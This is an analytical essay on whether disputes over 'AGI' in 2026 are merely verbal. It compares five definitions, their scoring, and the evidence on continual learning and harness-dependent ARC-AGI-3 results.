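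Whether a dispute is merely verbal is also a separate matter from whether the question in dispute has substance. Viktoria Knoll's *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* (2021) takes up the philosopher Ted Sider's account, on which a question lacks substance if some word in it has several equally good candidate meanings that give different answers. On this account, "Is the pope a bachelor?" lacks substance, because he is one if the word means an unmarried man, but not if it means an unmarried man who is eligible to marry. "Was Kant a bachelor?" gets the same answer on either meaning. Knoll argues that a merely verbal dispute can be about a question with substance, because it only requires two people to use a word differently, as the American and the German did with "billion". And a question without substance need not produce a merely verbal dispute, since people who happen to share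 a meaning can still disagree about the answer. Rebecca Johnson's complaint that "AGI" lacks a stable definition is about the question, so even if she is right, Walsh and Brockman may still disagree about what Astra can do.

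## What the parties mean by "AGI", and what happens when the word is removed

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey from two decades ago that collected more than seventy definitions of intelligence. The 2026 dispute is more manageable, because most people who explain what they mean by "AGI" use one of five accounts. We can start applying Chalmers's subscript gambit by giving each account its own term.

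Chalmers would label the different senses of "AGI" AGI1, AGI2 and so on, but this section uses words because they are easier to keep apart than numbers. AGI(tiers) is the sense Chen and colleagues used in *Nature*, where they sorted the evidence into tiers. AGI(levels) is the sense Google DeepMind researchers set out in "Levels of AGI" in 2023. AGI(profile) comes from *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including Marcus. AGI(learning) is the sense used by François Chollet, the researcher behind the ARC-AGI benchmarks. AGI(work) is the sense in OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles.

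| Sense | What it counts | Comparison class | What it leaves out | Verdict on systems of late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI(tiers) | Broad, competent behaviour | An individual human | Autonomy, a body, efficient learning, freedom from error | Yes; Chen and colleagues said so of the models of February |
| AGI(levels) | How many cognitive tasks a system can do, and how well | Skilled adults | Physical tasks; autonomy, which has its own scale | Not yet on DeepMind's 2025 rating ("emerging"), which is older than Astra |
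| AGI(profile) | Ten cognitive abilities, equally weighted | A well-educated adult | Physical skills, professional expertise | Unscored; GPT-5 got 57% in 2025, and AGI is 100% |
| AGI(learning) | Efficiency in acquiring skills on unfamiliar tasks | Ordinary people facing the same tasks | Knowledge and skills the system already has | Open; Astra beats most people at ARC-AGI-3, but ARC Prize does not call it AGI |
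| AGI(work) | Doing most economically valuable work autonomously | Human workers | Abilities that nobody pays for | Not shown; Astra scores between 41% and 73% on three tests of computer and office work |

Only one row has a plain yes. Two rows rest on scores or ratings from 2025, which predate the models people were arguing about in the autumn of 2026, so some of the confident denials that AGI has arrived are as poorly supported as the confident claims that it has.

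### How the five senses work

Chen and colleagues begin with a common informal definition, which counts a system as generally intelligent if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They then set aside human traits that they think general intelligence doesn't require. In passages that commenters quote at Daily Nous, they compare language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions without setting itself any goals, and conclude that intelligence does not require autonomy. They also dismiss the complaint that models need far more examples than children do, writing that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year.

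The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected at Daily Nous that good answers are not enough to show intelligence. In principle, a huge look-up table could hold a suitable reply to everything anyone might type, and nobody would call it intelligent. He argued that when we credit other people with intelligence, we rely partly on knowing that they are people and produce their answers roughly as we do. But according to Johnson, Chen's co-author Bergen agrees that language models learned about the world through processes unlike human learning. He and Maudlin could therefore agree about how the models work and what they can do, and still disagree about whether to call that "intelligence", so this part of their dispute looks verbal.

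Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, published some months before Astra came out, gives the easiest version of the DeepMind scheme to follow. The scheme considers all the tasks an AI might do and measures how many of them a system can do and how well. Both scales are continuous, so any cut-off is partly arbitrary, but the DeepMind researchers picked out several levels. A general system is "competent" if it does as well as the median skilled person, and "expert" if it reaches the 90th percentile. They chose skilled people because, as Todd puts it, we don't hire randomly selected humans for most jobs. A reader of his essay replied that even this standard is loose, since a mathematician with pencil and paper is far more capable than one without, and more capable again with mathematical software. The same problem arises with AI models, because what they can do also depends on the notes and tools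 a harness gives them.

Todd answered no to his own question. He thought the models of early 2026 were superhuman at reading and recalling information, but worse than almost everyone at some other things. They couldn't manage anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and they often failed at simple web navigation. Parts of this list may be out of date, since Astra is much better at using a computer. Forrester's analysts wrote in September that AGI was here but "just barely competent". If they meant the DeepMind level of that name, they put Astra a step above the 2025 rating.

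Hendrycks and colleagues replaced "a wide range of tasks" with a fixed list of ten abilities. They took the list from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on mental tests. The abilities are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each is worth up to 10% of the total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The test covers what a well-educated person can usually do, so a system does not need the combined knowledge of all experts to pass.

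GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got all ten points for mathematics and all ten for reading and writing, but only three for speed and none for long-term memory storage, which is the ability to learn something new and retain it. Each ability is capped at ten points, so further improvement in mathematics cannot raise the total. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, but under AGI(profile) this earns no more points than GPT-5 already got for mathematics. A system that stores nothing new can never score above 90%, however good it is at everything else.

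That explains how someone can watch machines do research mathematics and still say that AGI is some way off without being stubborn. It also shows how much depends on the weighting, which the researchers chose to emphasise breadth. Aguilera Briones adds that psychologists validated these tests on people, and that it is unclear whether an adapted test measures the same ability in a machine. Todd suspects that even a score of 100% would not be enough, because some missing abilities will be hard to test for.

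Chollet objects to measuring performance at all, because a system can perform well when its developers have prepared it thoroughly. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills on tasks it wasn't prepared for. He tries to measure this with the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which use puzzles that people find easy. In 2025 the best competition entry solved 24% of the private problems in the second version. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes the third version as the lowest common denominator across "novelty, ambiguity, planning, and adaptation", which real tasks also require. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that Astra took 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than the human players, though its overall score depended on the harness.

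If AGI(learning) meant a human-level score on ARC-AGI-3, it would have arrived in September, at least with the more generous harness. ARC Prize's staff resist that conclusion because the games are closed and follow fixed rules. They treat the benchmark as a sample of the ability, not its definition. That is reasonable, but they haven't stated what result would convince them that it has arrived. Aguilera Briones makes the opposite complaint, that a definition tied so closely to one class of puzzle may end up measuring skill at those puzzles.

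AGI(work) requires a system to be "highly autonomous" and to outperform people at most economically valuable work. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* takes the first requirement to mean that no person directs every step, and the second to mean that the system is capable across many kinds of work. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra also scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete a workflow with many steps. These are clear improvements, but none of the three tests measures what share of paid work a system could take over. Some months earlier, Todd thought it obvious that people would not yet prefer an AI to a human for almost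 any job.

Brockman does not seem to use his own company's definition. In the spring he said he was "70 to 80% there", according to R&D World, and described AGI as a system that could do almost any intellectual task that involves using a computer. By September he told Stratechery, "For me personally, I do think we're there." His standard doesn't mention workers or economic value, so it is closer to AGI(levels), though it leaves the human standard vague. Rebecca Johnson told Information Age that OpenAI's own definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra. She is right if Brockman's claim is about AGI(work). But if he means what he described in the spring, she has shown only that OpenAI uses the word in two ways.

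The Hornet, a business newsletter written by a chief executive with AGI research in peer review, distinguishes four thresholds for AGI. "AGI 1" is the ability to reason and combine knowledge, which the author thinks AI has achieved. "AGI 2" is the ability to act in the world and get results, where the author sees progress but a long way to go. "AGI 3" requires an inner life and "AGI 4" moral and cultural behaviour, and the author finds neither in today's systems. None of the five main definitions requires consciousness or morality, so a person who denies that AGI has arrived because Astra has no inner life is using a sense that hardly any of the other parties share. Whether a machine could have an inner life, however, is plainly not a verbal question.

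With the labels in place, much of the dispute disappears. Chen and colleagues can hold that Astra is AGI(tiers) and concede that GPT-5 fell far short of AGI(profile). Todd can accept both statements. He would still object to calling today's systems AGI, because he wants to warn people that true AGI would make things "much wilder than today", and he fears that they will relax if they hear it is already here. No test result would settle that disagreement, because it is about which sense deserves the name. But people who agree on every definition can still disagree about whether Astra is AGI(work), AGI(profile) or AGI(levels), because that depends on what it can do.

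### Scoring the definitions

Aguilera Briones tried to compare the definitions more formally in a preprint of June 2026. The framework, called DAF-AGI (Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI), rates how well a definition would serve a public referee who had to decide whether AGI had arrived. It has five criteria:

1. Can competent people turn the definition into a test and agree on the result?
2. Does it require breadth, fixed before anyone sees how a system performs?
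3. Does it state whether autonomy is necessary?
4. Does it specify what or whom to compare the system with?
5. Does it keep the same meaning over time?

A separate audit covers who wrote the definition and who may change it. Aguilera Briones rated each family of definitions high, partial or low on every criterion, then checked whether one version of the arrival claim holds under each. That version says today's generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many individual cognitive tasks.

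| Family of definitions | Testable | Broad | Clear on autonomy | Clear comparison | Stable | Verdict on the arrival claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: beats humans at many tasks | partial | low | low | low | low | yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic: OpenAI's Charter | partial | partial | partial | partial | partial | undecided without evidence that AI is replacing labour broadly |
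| Capability scale: DeepMind's levels | partial | high | high | partial | partial | no, "emerging" |
| Psychometric: Hendrycks and colleagues | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |
| Skill acquisition: Chollet | high | high | partial | high | partial | no |

The paper also includes a sixth position, that no single definition of AGI is possible or desirable. This position rated low on testability, set no threshold to which the other criteria could apply, and led to no verdict. So only the performance definition supported the claim, and it had the worst ratings. Its weakness is that the person making the claim can choose the tasks, even after seeing what the system does well.

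Aguilera Briones also notes that the claim gains some of its plausibility from the phrase "better than a well-educated adult." The phrase sounds demanding because, for Hendrycks and colleagues, it means matching that adult across all ten abilities. People who make the claim keep the phrase but require only that the system win on many separate tasks. A single argument can therefore contain a verbal confusion even when nobody is disputing it. People who make the claim could reply that the stricter definitions set the bar in the wrong place, and that a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do should not also have to solve artificial puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument for preferring a different definition, but thinks its advocates should make it openly.

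Aguilera Briones alone made these ratings, selected and grouped the definitions, and wrote the criteria, and acknowledges that independent raters have yet to try the framework. A check that grouped the definitions differently found the same mismatch, but the same person did the regrouping. How well a definition works also depends on its purpose. A referee needs a fixed test, whereas someone who wants an early warning of danger might reasonably prefer a vaguer definition under which systems qualify as AGI too soon.

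The evidence is also old, since Aguilera Briones relied on sources from 2024 and 2025, when the best result on Chollet's puzzles was that 24%. Astra's results on the next version do not prove that it is AGI(learning), but they make the "no" in the last row much less secure. The low ratings of the performance definition should last longer, because they concern its wording and not any machine. But not all of them apply to Chen and colleagues, whose argument belongs roughly to this family. They say explicitly that intelligence does not require autonomy, so their version would rate better on that criterion than the generic one did. It would rate no better on testability, since they deny that there is any "bright line" test.

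### Astra and the older tests

In September, four days after Huang's post, the AGI Society's staff published a comparison that drew on fresher evidence. They pointed out that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a level of evidence, so they collected the tests that researchers had proposed over the years and compared Astra's results with them.

They listed far more than the five definitions above. In their table, the evidence for the imitation game and the Lovelace test comes from earlier GPT models, not from Astra. A machine passes the Lovelace test by producing something its designers cannot explain from its design. The employment test, a precursor of AGI(work) from the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, is whether machines could do the jobs that people are paid to do. The list also includes the Marcus–Brundage tasks and proposals involving robots, self-driving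 cars, or the length of the tasks that a system can finish by itself. Alongside the results for computer work, the staff reported that Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and, with tools, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard set of academic questions.

The staff concluded that the results are evidence about several proposed components of general intelligence, but that nobody had evaluated Astra directly on some of the others. That is a useful correction to both sides. People who say that Astra "fails" the coffee test cannot point to a failed attempt. It would be more accurate to say that Astra has no body, which nobody disputes.

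The staff also raised a problem that no definition of "AGI" resolves. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and OpenAI then used Astra to formalise and check it. The staff observe that Astra can't necessarily do what several systems have done together. "AI" in "AI has reached AGI" may mean one model, one model with a particular harness, or everything a company has built. Two people who agreed on a definition of AGI could still misunderstand each other if they meant different things by "AI".

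### Huang and Marcus without the word

When Huang said on Lex Fridman's podcast in March that AGI had been achieved, he meant, by R&D World's account, an agent that creates a billion-dollar app, which goes viral briefly before it "kind of dies away". But he also said that "the odds of 100,000 of those agents building Nvidia is 0%." We can call this sense AGI(app).

In a keynote at the Royal Society in October 2025, which went online the following March, Marcus called large language models "deeply flawed imitators" that do stupid things all the time and often fail when a task differs from those in their training. He was not replying to Huang then, but he did in September, after Huang's post about Astra. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes him as saying, "By conventional definitions, Astra still falls short." By his count, Astra passed one or two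 of the ten tasks on his list, of which he and Brundage required eight.

Without the word "AGI", Huang's claim in the spring is that an AI agent can create an app that is briefly worth a billion dollars. Marcus, using the definition he signed with Hendrycks, denies that any existing system matches a well-educated adult across the whole range of mental abilities. The ten tasks would give another version of his denial, which he seems to prefer now, and Forrester's analysts complain about the switch. Huang's and Marcus's claims don't conflict, because a deeply flawed imitator could still happen to create a popular app, particularly if thousands of agents tried and only one had to succeed.

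They also agree about a good deal. Huang concedes a lot when he puts the agents' odds of building Nvidia at zero, since a company like that depends on people who can pursue plans for years, learn from mistakes and be trusted with decisions. Marcus would hardly put the odds higher. Huang has not directly addressed AGI(profile), but his remark about Nvidia suggests he would not claim it had arrived.

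Whether any factual dispute remains depends on what Marcus thinks of AGI(app). If he accepts that an agent could build such an app, his dispute with Huang in the spring was wholly verbal. If he doesn't, they also disagree about a fact, and finding the app should settle it. According to TechSpot, Huang cited the popularity of agents such as OpenClaw in March. Their popularity shows that people like using agents, but it is poor evidence that an agent can build a business.

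Two questions are better candidates for what divides them. One is how often language models fail on unfamiliar tasks. If Marcus became convinced that they rarely do, he would have to reconsider his verdict. The answer wouldn't change Huang's verdict, at least in the sense he gave "AGI" in the spring, because an app that dies away after a few weeks only needs to work for that long. The question therefore fails Chalmers's test, which requires the answer to lead both parties to agree.

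The other is whether the money is well spent. Marcus told his audience in London that society was making "literally a trillion dollar bet" on the premise that AGI is close. Huang sells the chips that the money buys, and would presumably disagree. This dispute is separate from the one over whether AGI has arrived, because either man could change his mind about the investment and keep his position on arrival. Huang could still maintain that an agent had made a billion-dollar app, and Marcus could still deny that any system matches an educated adult. The dispute over investment may be the one that both men care about most, but it has little to do with the meaning of "AGI", except that investors may be more generous if they hear that AGI has arrived.

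Their exchange in September is harder to analyse, because Huang didn't define the word. The Next Web (2026) reports that he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, whose company Crusoe had built OpenAI's data centre campus in Abilene, Texas, and who had called the town "the birthplace of AGI". Without the word "AGI", Huang's post contains only congratulations and some figures about chips, and Marcus did not contest the figures. He complained that declaring victory without a definition "simply muddies the waters". Chalmers would agree, because until Huang says which sense he means, nobody can tell whether Marcus has contradicted him or only refused to use the word in the same way.

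### Why the definitions came apart

People agree less about what counts as AGI as machines get closer to it. In June 2026, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offered an explanation by comparing AGI to the San Francisco Bay Area. From a thousand miles away, "the Bay Area" is a good enough destination, because the routes to San Francisco and San Jose are the same for most of the journey. The roads divide nearer the coast, and two passengers who never discussed which city they wanted may disagree about whether they have arrived.

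Abilities that people once expected machines to acquire together have arrived separately. A person who does well on one kind of mental test is likely to do fairly well on others, and someone who could win a medal at the mathematics olympiad could almost certainly learn to use an unfamiliar website or arrange for someone to decorate a bathroom. So people naturally assumed that any machine good enough for the olympiad could do these things too. While that assumption held, it made little difference whether one defined AGI by conversation, learning or work, because a machine that met one definition would soon have met them all.

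The models that companies built have very uneven abilities. GPT-5 scored full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories, a combination that would be very surprising in a healthy adult. Even Brockman, in the spring, called the technology "very jagged" and said that it was superhuman at many tasks but still struggled with some basic ones. Such a system can satisfy AGI(tiers) years before it satisfies AGI(profile), and each camp can cite the results that fit the meaning it started with.

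The disagreement should therefore be greatest over systems of intermediate ability. A pocket calculator is not AGI on any of the five definitions, and a machine that could do every kind of mental work as well as the best people, and learn new kinds as quickly, would satisfy all of them. If AI systems gain the abilities they lack, people will stop arguing about which definition is right, because all five will lead to the same verdict, as they did in 1990. How long that takes depends on which abilities are missing.

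### The questions that remain

Some differences between the definitions produce little factual disagreement. LeCun and Walsh can count bodily skills or the abilities of an eight-year-old as part of general intelligence, and Chen and colleagues can leave the body out, but they all know that Astra cannot make a sandwich. Other differences concern matters on which people's beliefs do conflict. Four of these come up repeatedly when the word "AGI" is removed.

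Hendrycks and colleagues' score gives up to ten points for continual learning, the ability to acquire new skills and knowledge after deployment and keep them. GPT-5 got none. Todd similarly complained that the models of early 2026 could not learn from experience beyond roughly a week's worth of context. Whether a model that keeps good notes has overcome this limit depends partly on what "learning" means, but we can test whether it does better in its tenth week on a job than in its first without settling that.

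The definitions differ most sharply over autonomy. OpenAI's Charter requires it, the DeepMind researchers put it on a separate scale, and Chen and colleagues exclude it. Will Conner, commenting at Daily Nous, thought it plausible that general intelligence requires forming new goals in response to new situations, which would rule out current models regardless of their test scores. Even if we set his requirement aside, we can still ask how much work current systems finish without a person stepping in.

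People who agree about every example still disagree about reliability. Chen and colleagues excuse the models' false statements because humans also have false memories and assert them confidently. Elisa Freschi replied at Daily Nous that the machines make mistakes quite unlike ours. Another commenter added that a philosophy professor can tell you roughly where her knowledge is thin, but nobody can predict where a language model will go wrong. If that is true, it matters to anyone deciding when to check a model's work, whether or not they call the model AGI.

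Economic impact matters by definition for AGI(work), and Todd thinks it is the main reason to care about the human level. He argues that a machine that could do nearly everything a person can do would be more like an increase in the number of workers than a new tool, and that growth might accelerate far beyond the usual 2% a year. Chen and colleagues had already objected that profitability is only a possible result of intelligence. But a person who expects that kind of growth soon and a person who doesn't will make different plans, and they can find out who is right without using the word "AGI".

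## Continual learning: can current systems learn on the job?

Most employees are more useful after six months than on their first day, but a language model with fixed weights begins every session with the same abilities, plus whatever notes its harness supplies. This difference is a large part of why some people deny that AGI has arrived.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, complained in a widely read blog post in June 2025 that language models do not get better at a job with practice, as people do. He estimated that he had spent over a hundred hours trying to make them useful to his show. He rated them five out of ten at tidying transcripts, picking out clips to post and helping him write essays, but they did not improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and his audience liked, and he could find no way to give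 a model that kind of feedback.

He compared it to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once and sending her away when she makes a mistake. The teacher writes down what went wrong and gives the notes to the next student, who has never played either. Nobody would learn this way, however good the notes became.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, holds AI agents to the standard of an employee or an intern. In *AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with Patel, he said that people don't give agents an employee's work because the agents can't do it. He said they weren't intelligent enough, handled too few kinds of input, used computers badly and forgot what people told them. He guessed that fixing all this would take about ten years.

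### What would change their minds

Under the test in Patel's post, AI learns on the job if an AI video editor, after six months of working for him, understands his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would, and if AI can do the same in any other white-collar job. He put the odds of this happening by 2032 at fifty-fifty.

Progress on continual learning might not persuade Patel that AGI had arrived. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) defined AGI as roughly the ability to automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs completely. He predicted that companies would make significant progress on continual learning by 2030, but that he would still say AGI had not arrived because something else was missing. He expected to be accused of moving the goalposts, and replied that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could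 automate half of all knowledge work. It could not, so he concluded that his old idea of AGI had been too narrow.

Patel will therefore deny that AGI has arrived if systems can't learn on the job, but partial success won't persuade him that it has. The same goes for Karpathy, since an agent with a perfect memory would still have the other faults on his list. Neither man was replying to Brockman or Huang. When Karpathy gave his interview, the best model he used was GPT-5 Pro, and Patel's essays on the subject all came out before Astra.

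### Three senses of "continual learning"

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from early 2026, describes learning as what happens when a model updates its weights. In this sense, a released language model learns nothing. When Claude seems to remember a user, it is only looking up stored information in a separate database. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* reports the common view that continual learning is a huge missing capability, then in the next sentence describes its current form as text files that a harness inserts into the model's context. Both statements are true, but only because "continual learning" means something different in each.

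We can separate three senses:

- **learning(weights):** the system's weights change as a result of its use.
- **learning(memory):** information from one session affects later sessions, wherever the system keeps it.
- **learning(job):** the system gets better at a job over months of doing it, as a good employee does.

Today's commercial language models lack learning(weights) and have learning(memory). Two people who agree about that can still argue over whether the models "learn continually", but their dispute is verbal. Whether any model has learning(job) is a factual question and much harder to answer. Learning(job) is also the only one of the three that Patel's test mentions. He thinks it will require learning(weights), but that is an empirical claim that could turn out to be false.

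### How developers attempt it

In-context learning relies only on the text in the context window. It can be impressive within a session. When Patel writes an essay with a model, its first few paragraphs are bad, but after he rewrites one and shows it the result, its next suggestions are good. The model loses this improvement when the session ends. Karpathy compares the window to working memory, and the weights to a hazy recollection of something read a year ago. In the same interview, Patel quantified the difference. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so the version with 70 billion weights retains about 0.07 bits per training token. Each token in its context window takes up about 320 kilobytes, roughly 35 million times as much.

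If the trouble is that sessions end, one could try to fit the whole job into a single session. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel rejects the argument that, because new employees need six months to become productive, a model should be given a window that holds six months. The largest windows hold about two million tokens, or some 25 novels. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour. At that rate, six months of full-time work comes to about two million words, slightly more than the largest windows can hold.

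So the length of the window may not be the main obstacle, at least for text-based work. Images and video fill a window much faster. Models also tend to get worse as the window fills up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than they later offer to customers. Long contexts also take a lot of memory: at Llama 3's rate, two million tokens would need about 640 gigabytes for a single user, though newer designs need less.

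Memory files carry information from one session to the next. The model writes notes, or a program stores past conversations and searches them for passages that look relevant, which engineers call retrieval. Transformer compares such a model to Leonard in the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body. The model can leave something important out of its notes. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked out together because its summary had left out the reason for it. The model can also bring up stored information where it isn't relevant. Pathways AI complains that Claude will end an answer about fruit flies by explaining how the question bears on the user's job search. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) cites several papers from the same year on such failures, including *Useful memories become faulty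 when continuously updated by LLMs*.

Periodic fine-tuning does change a model's weights, but in batches, after developers have collected new examples to train it on. A version called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) uses less computing power by freezing the original weights and adding small trainable layers on top. Each set of layers needs about as much memory as a short phone video. Transformer likens this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, which works for small changes but couldn't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

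Someone also has to supply the examples. Patel recalls a biologist saying that AI would struggle to tell whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do it. Patel thinks this missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of such small tasks. Current training methods may also need hundreds or thousands of attempts at a problem that a student would practise once or twice. An employee who loses a court case or a big customer cannot go through it again a thousand times to find out which decision was the mistake.

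Some people think this gap is shallower. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented under Patel's June 2025 post that simple fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would probably handle the podcast tasks, but that nobody had yet turned it into an easy-to-use product. He thinks models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but that both differences are a matter of degree and are shrinking. Another commenter, who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, expected developers to fine-tune their models every week and then every day, until the updates became continuous. He saw a 50% chance of that kind of learning by the end of 2028.

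Online updating would change the weights as each new experience comes in. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so changing them to fit something new can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and Transformer reports some evidence that forgetting is worse in larger language models. Mixing old examples in with the new ones reduces the damage but requires more computation for each update. Brains seem to avoid the problem by storing new memories quickly in one region, the hippocampus, while the neocortex changes slowly.

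Google's researchers have tried similar divisions of labour. Their Titans design attaches a small memory module to a larger, frozen model, and the module updates its own weights when something surprising happens. Nested Learning, a later proposal, gives one model some layers that change quickly and others that change slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard designs on several benchmarks. But it has at most 1.3 billion weights, against an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro, and the benchmarks tested whether it forgot things, not whether it could pick up new skills in real settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the approach probably just made the model "forget a little bit less".

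Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is much more confident. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with ideas that he and his former student Khurram Javed have developed. The two have just founded a company to build agents that learn from experience, so their optimism is unsurprising. A cure would also create new problems. Users could teach a model to be racist, and the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that safety tests done before a model's release may not stay valid if the model keeps changing.

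### Tests of learning across tasks

GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage in Hendrycks and colleagues' battery of tests. This is the clearest published result, but it dates from 2025. Several newer benchmarks test memory more directly.

*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests five models, including Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT 5.4, on tasks made up of many instances, so that a system can learn from earlier ones. It compares several memory methods. One keeps the whole history in the context window, and another gives the model a notepad that it updates at every step. A third uses Mem0, a program that automatically extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant. The researchers run each task five times and may change the order of the instances, because a favorable order could be mistaken for learning.

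This is a good way to compare kinds of memory. But the researchers use the models through their makers' ordinary interfaces and don't change the weights, so the benchmark cannot show whether changing them would work better. The tests are also short compared with a job. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), an October benchmark of learning from experience, cites a test for AI "coworkers" that spans several days, whereas Patel's video editor gets six months.

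Outside the laboratory, the clearest examples of AI systems that keep learning from their users are social media recommendation algorithms, as Transformer points out. They adapt to each user's interests in real time, but they do not do an employee's job. Assistants based on language models still depend on notes. In an advertisement in the September 2026 episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that the assistant Grok Bot now matches his notes to each rough cut of an interview, suggests edits based on a file of his preferences, and sends him its choice of clips. This is close to the work he rated at five out of ten the year before. Advertisements are weak evidence, and he still employs editors, but a preference file seems to have helped him more than the saxophone story would suggest.

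### ARC-AGI-3 and the memory between moves

The most discussed evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small games without instructions. Each game takes many moves, so players have to remember what they have learned. How much a model can remember depends on the harness.

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, though it had solved open problems in mathematics and beaten a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time from a record of its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long conversation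 instead of cutting it off. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%, since players who solve a game in too many moves lose marks.

ARC Prize took OpenAI's point seriously enough to publish results for both kinds of harness from then on, though OpenAI would of course prefer to find the fault in the test and not in its model. ARC Prize ran Astra on its Standard harness, where a model keeps only its own notes, and on its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's memory features. The table shows both scores at each reasoning level, the gap between them in percentage points, and the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

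| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Gap (points) | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 | $50,000 | $23,000 |

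With the Provider Adapter, the reasoning setting barely matters. Astra with no reasoning on this harness beats Astra with maximum reasoning on the other by 34 points, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With no reasoning, there should be little hidden reasoning to preserve, so most of the gain may come from keeping an intact record of the game, though ARC Prize doesn't report the two features separately. On the games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it also used 49% fewer tokens with the Provider Adapter.

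The harness doesn't explain the whole gain, because a better model and a better memory each raised the score a great deal. Many news reports, including The Next Web's at first, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but these scores came from different harnesses. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%. Sol scored only 38.3% when OpenAI gave it much the same help as Astra, though on a different set of games. Strands Agents claims that Claude Opus 5, which scored 30.16% without its harness, scored 99.95% with it. If other testers can reproduce that figure, the harness matters even more than Astra's results suggest.

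Whether the Provider Adapter's stored state belongs to Astra or to the scaffolding around it looks like a wholly verbal question. If we use Chalmers's method again and ban "Astra", "system" and "scaffolding", both sides can agree that a model produced some reasoning, that software stored it and gave it back, and that the weights stayed the same throughout. They can also agree on the scores with and without the stored reasoning. It is hard to find anything left for them to disagree about.

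Both sides can draw an analogy with the human testers. The testers could remember their earlier moves, which is a reason to let a model keep its reasoning, but they had no scratch pad and couldn't run code, which is a reason to exclude other kinds of help. ARC Prize applies the second argument to PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness that let Astra write its own software. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and finally one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

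A related factual question is how much work people did for the particular task. If engineers had to build a new harness for every new kind of game, the flexibility would come from them rather than the model. That worry has little force here because the Provider Adapter relies on features that OpenAI already uses in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex.

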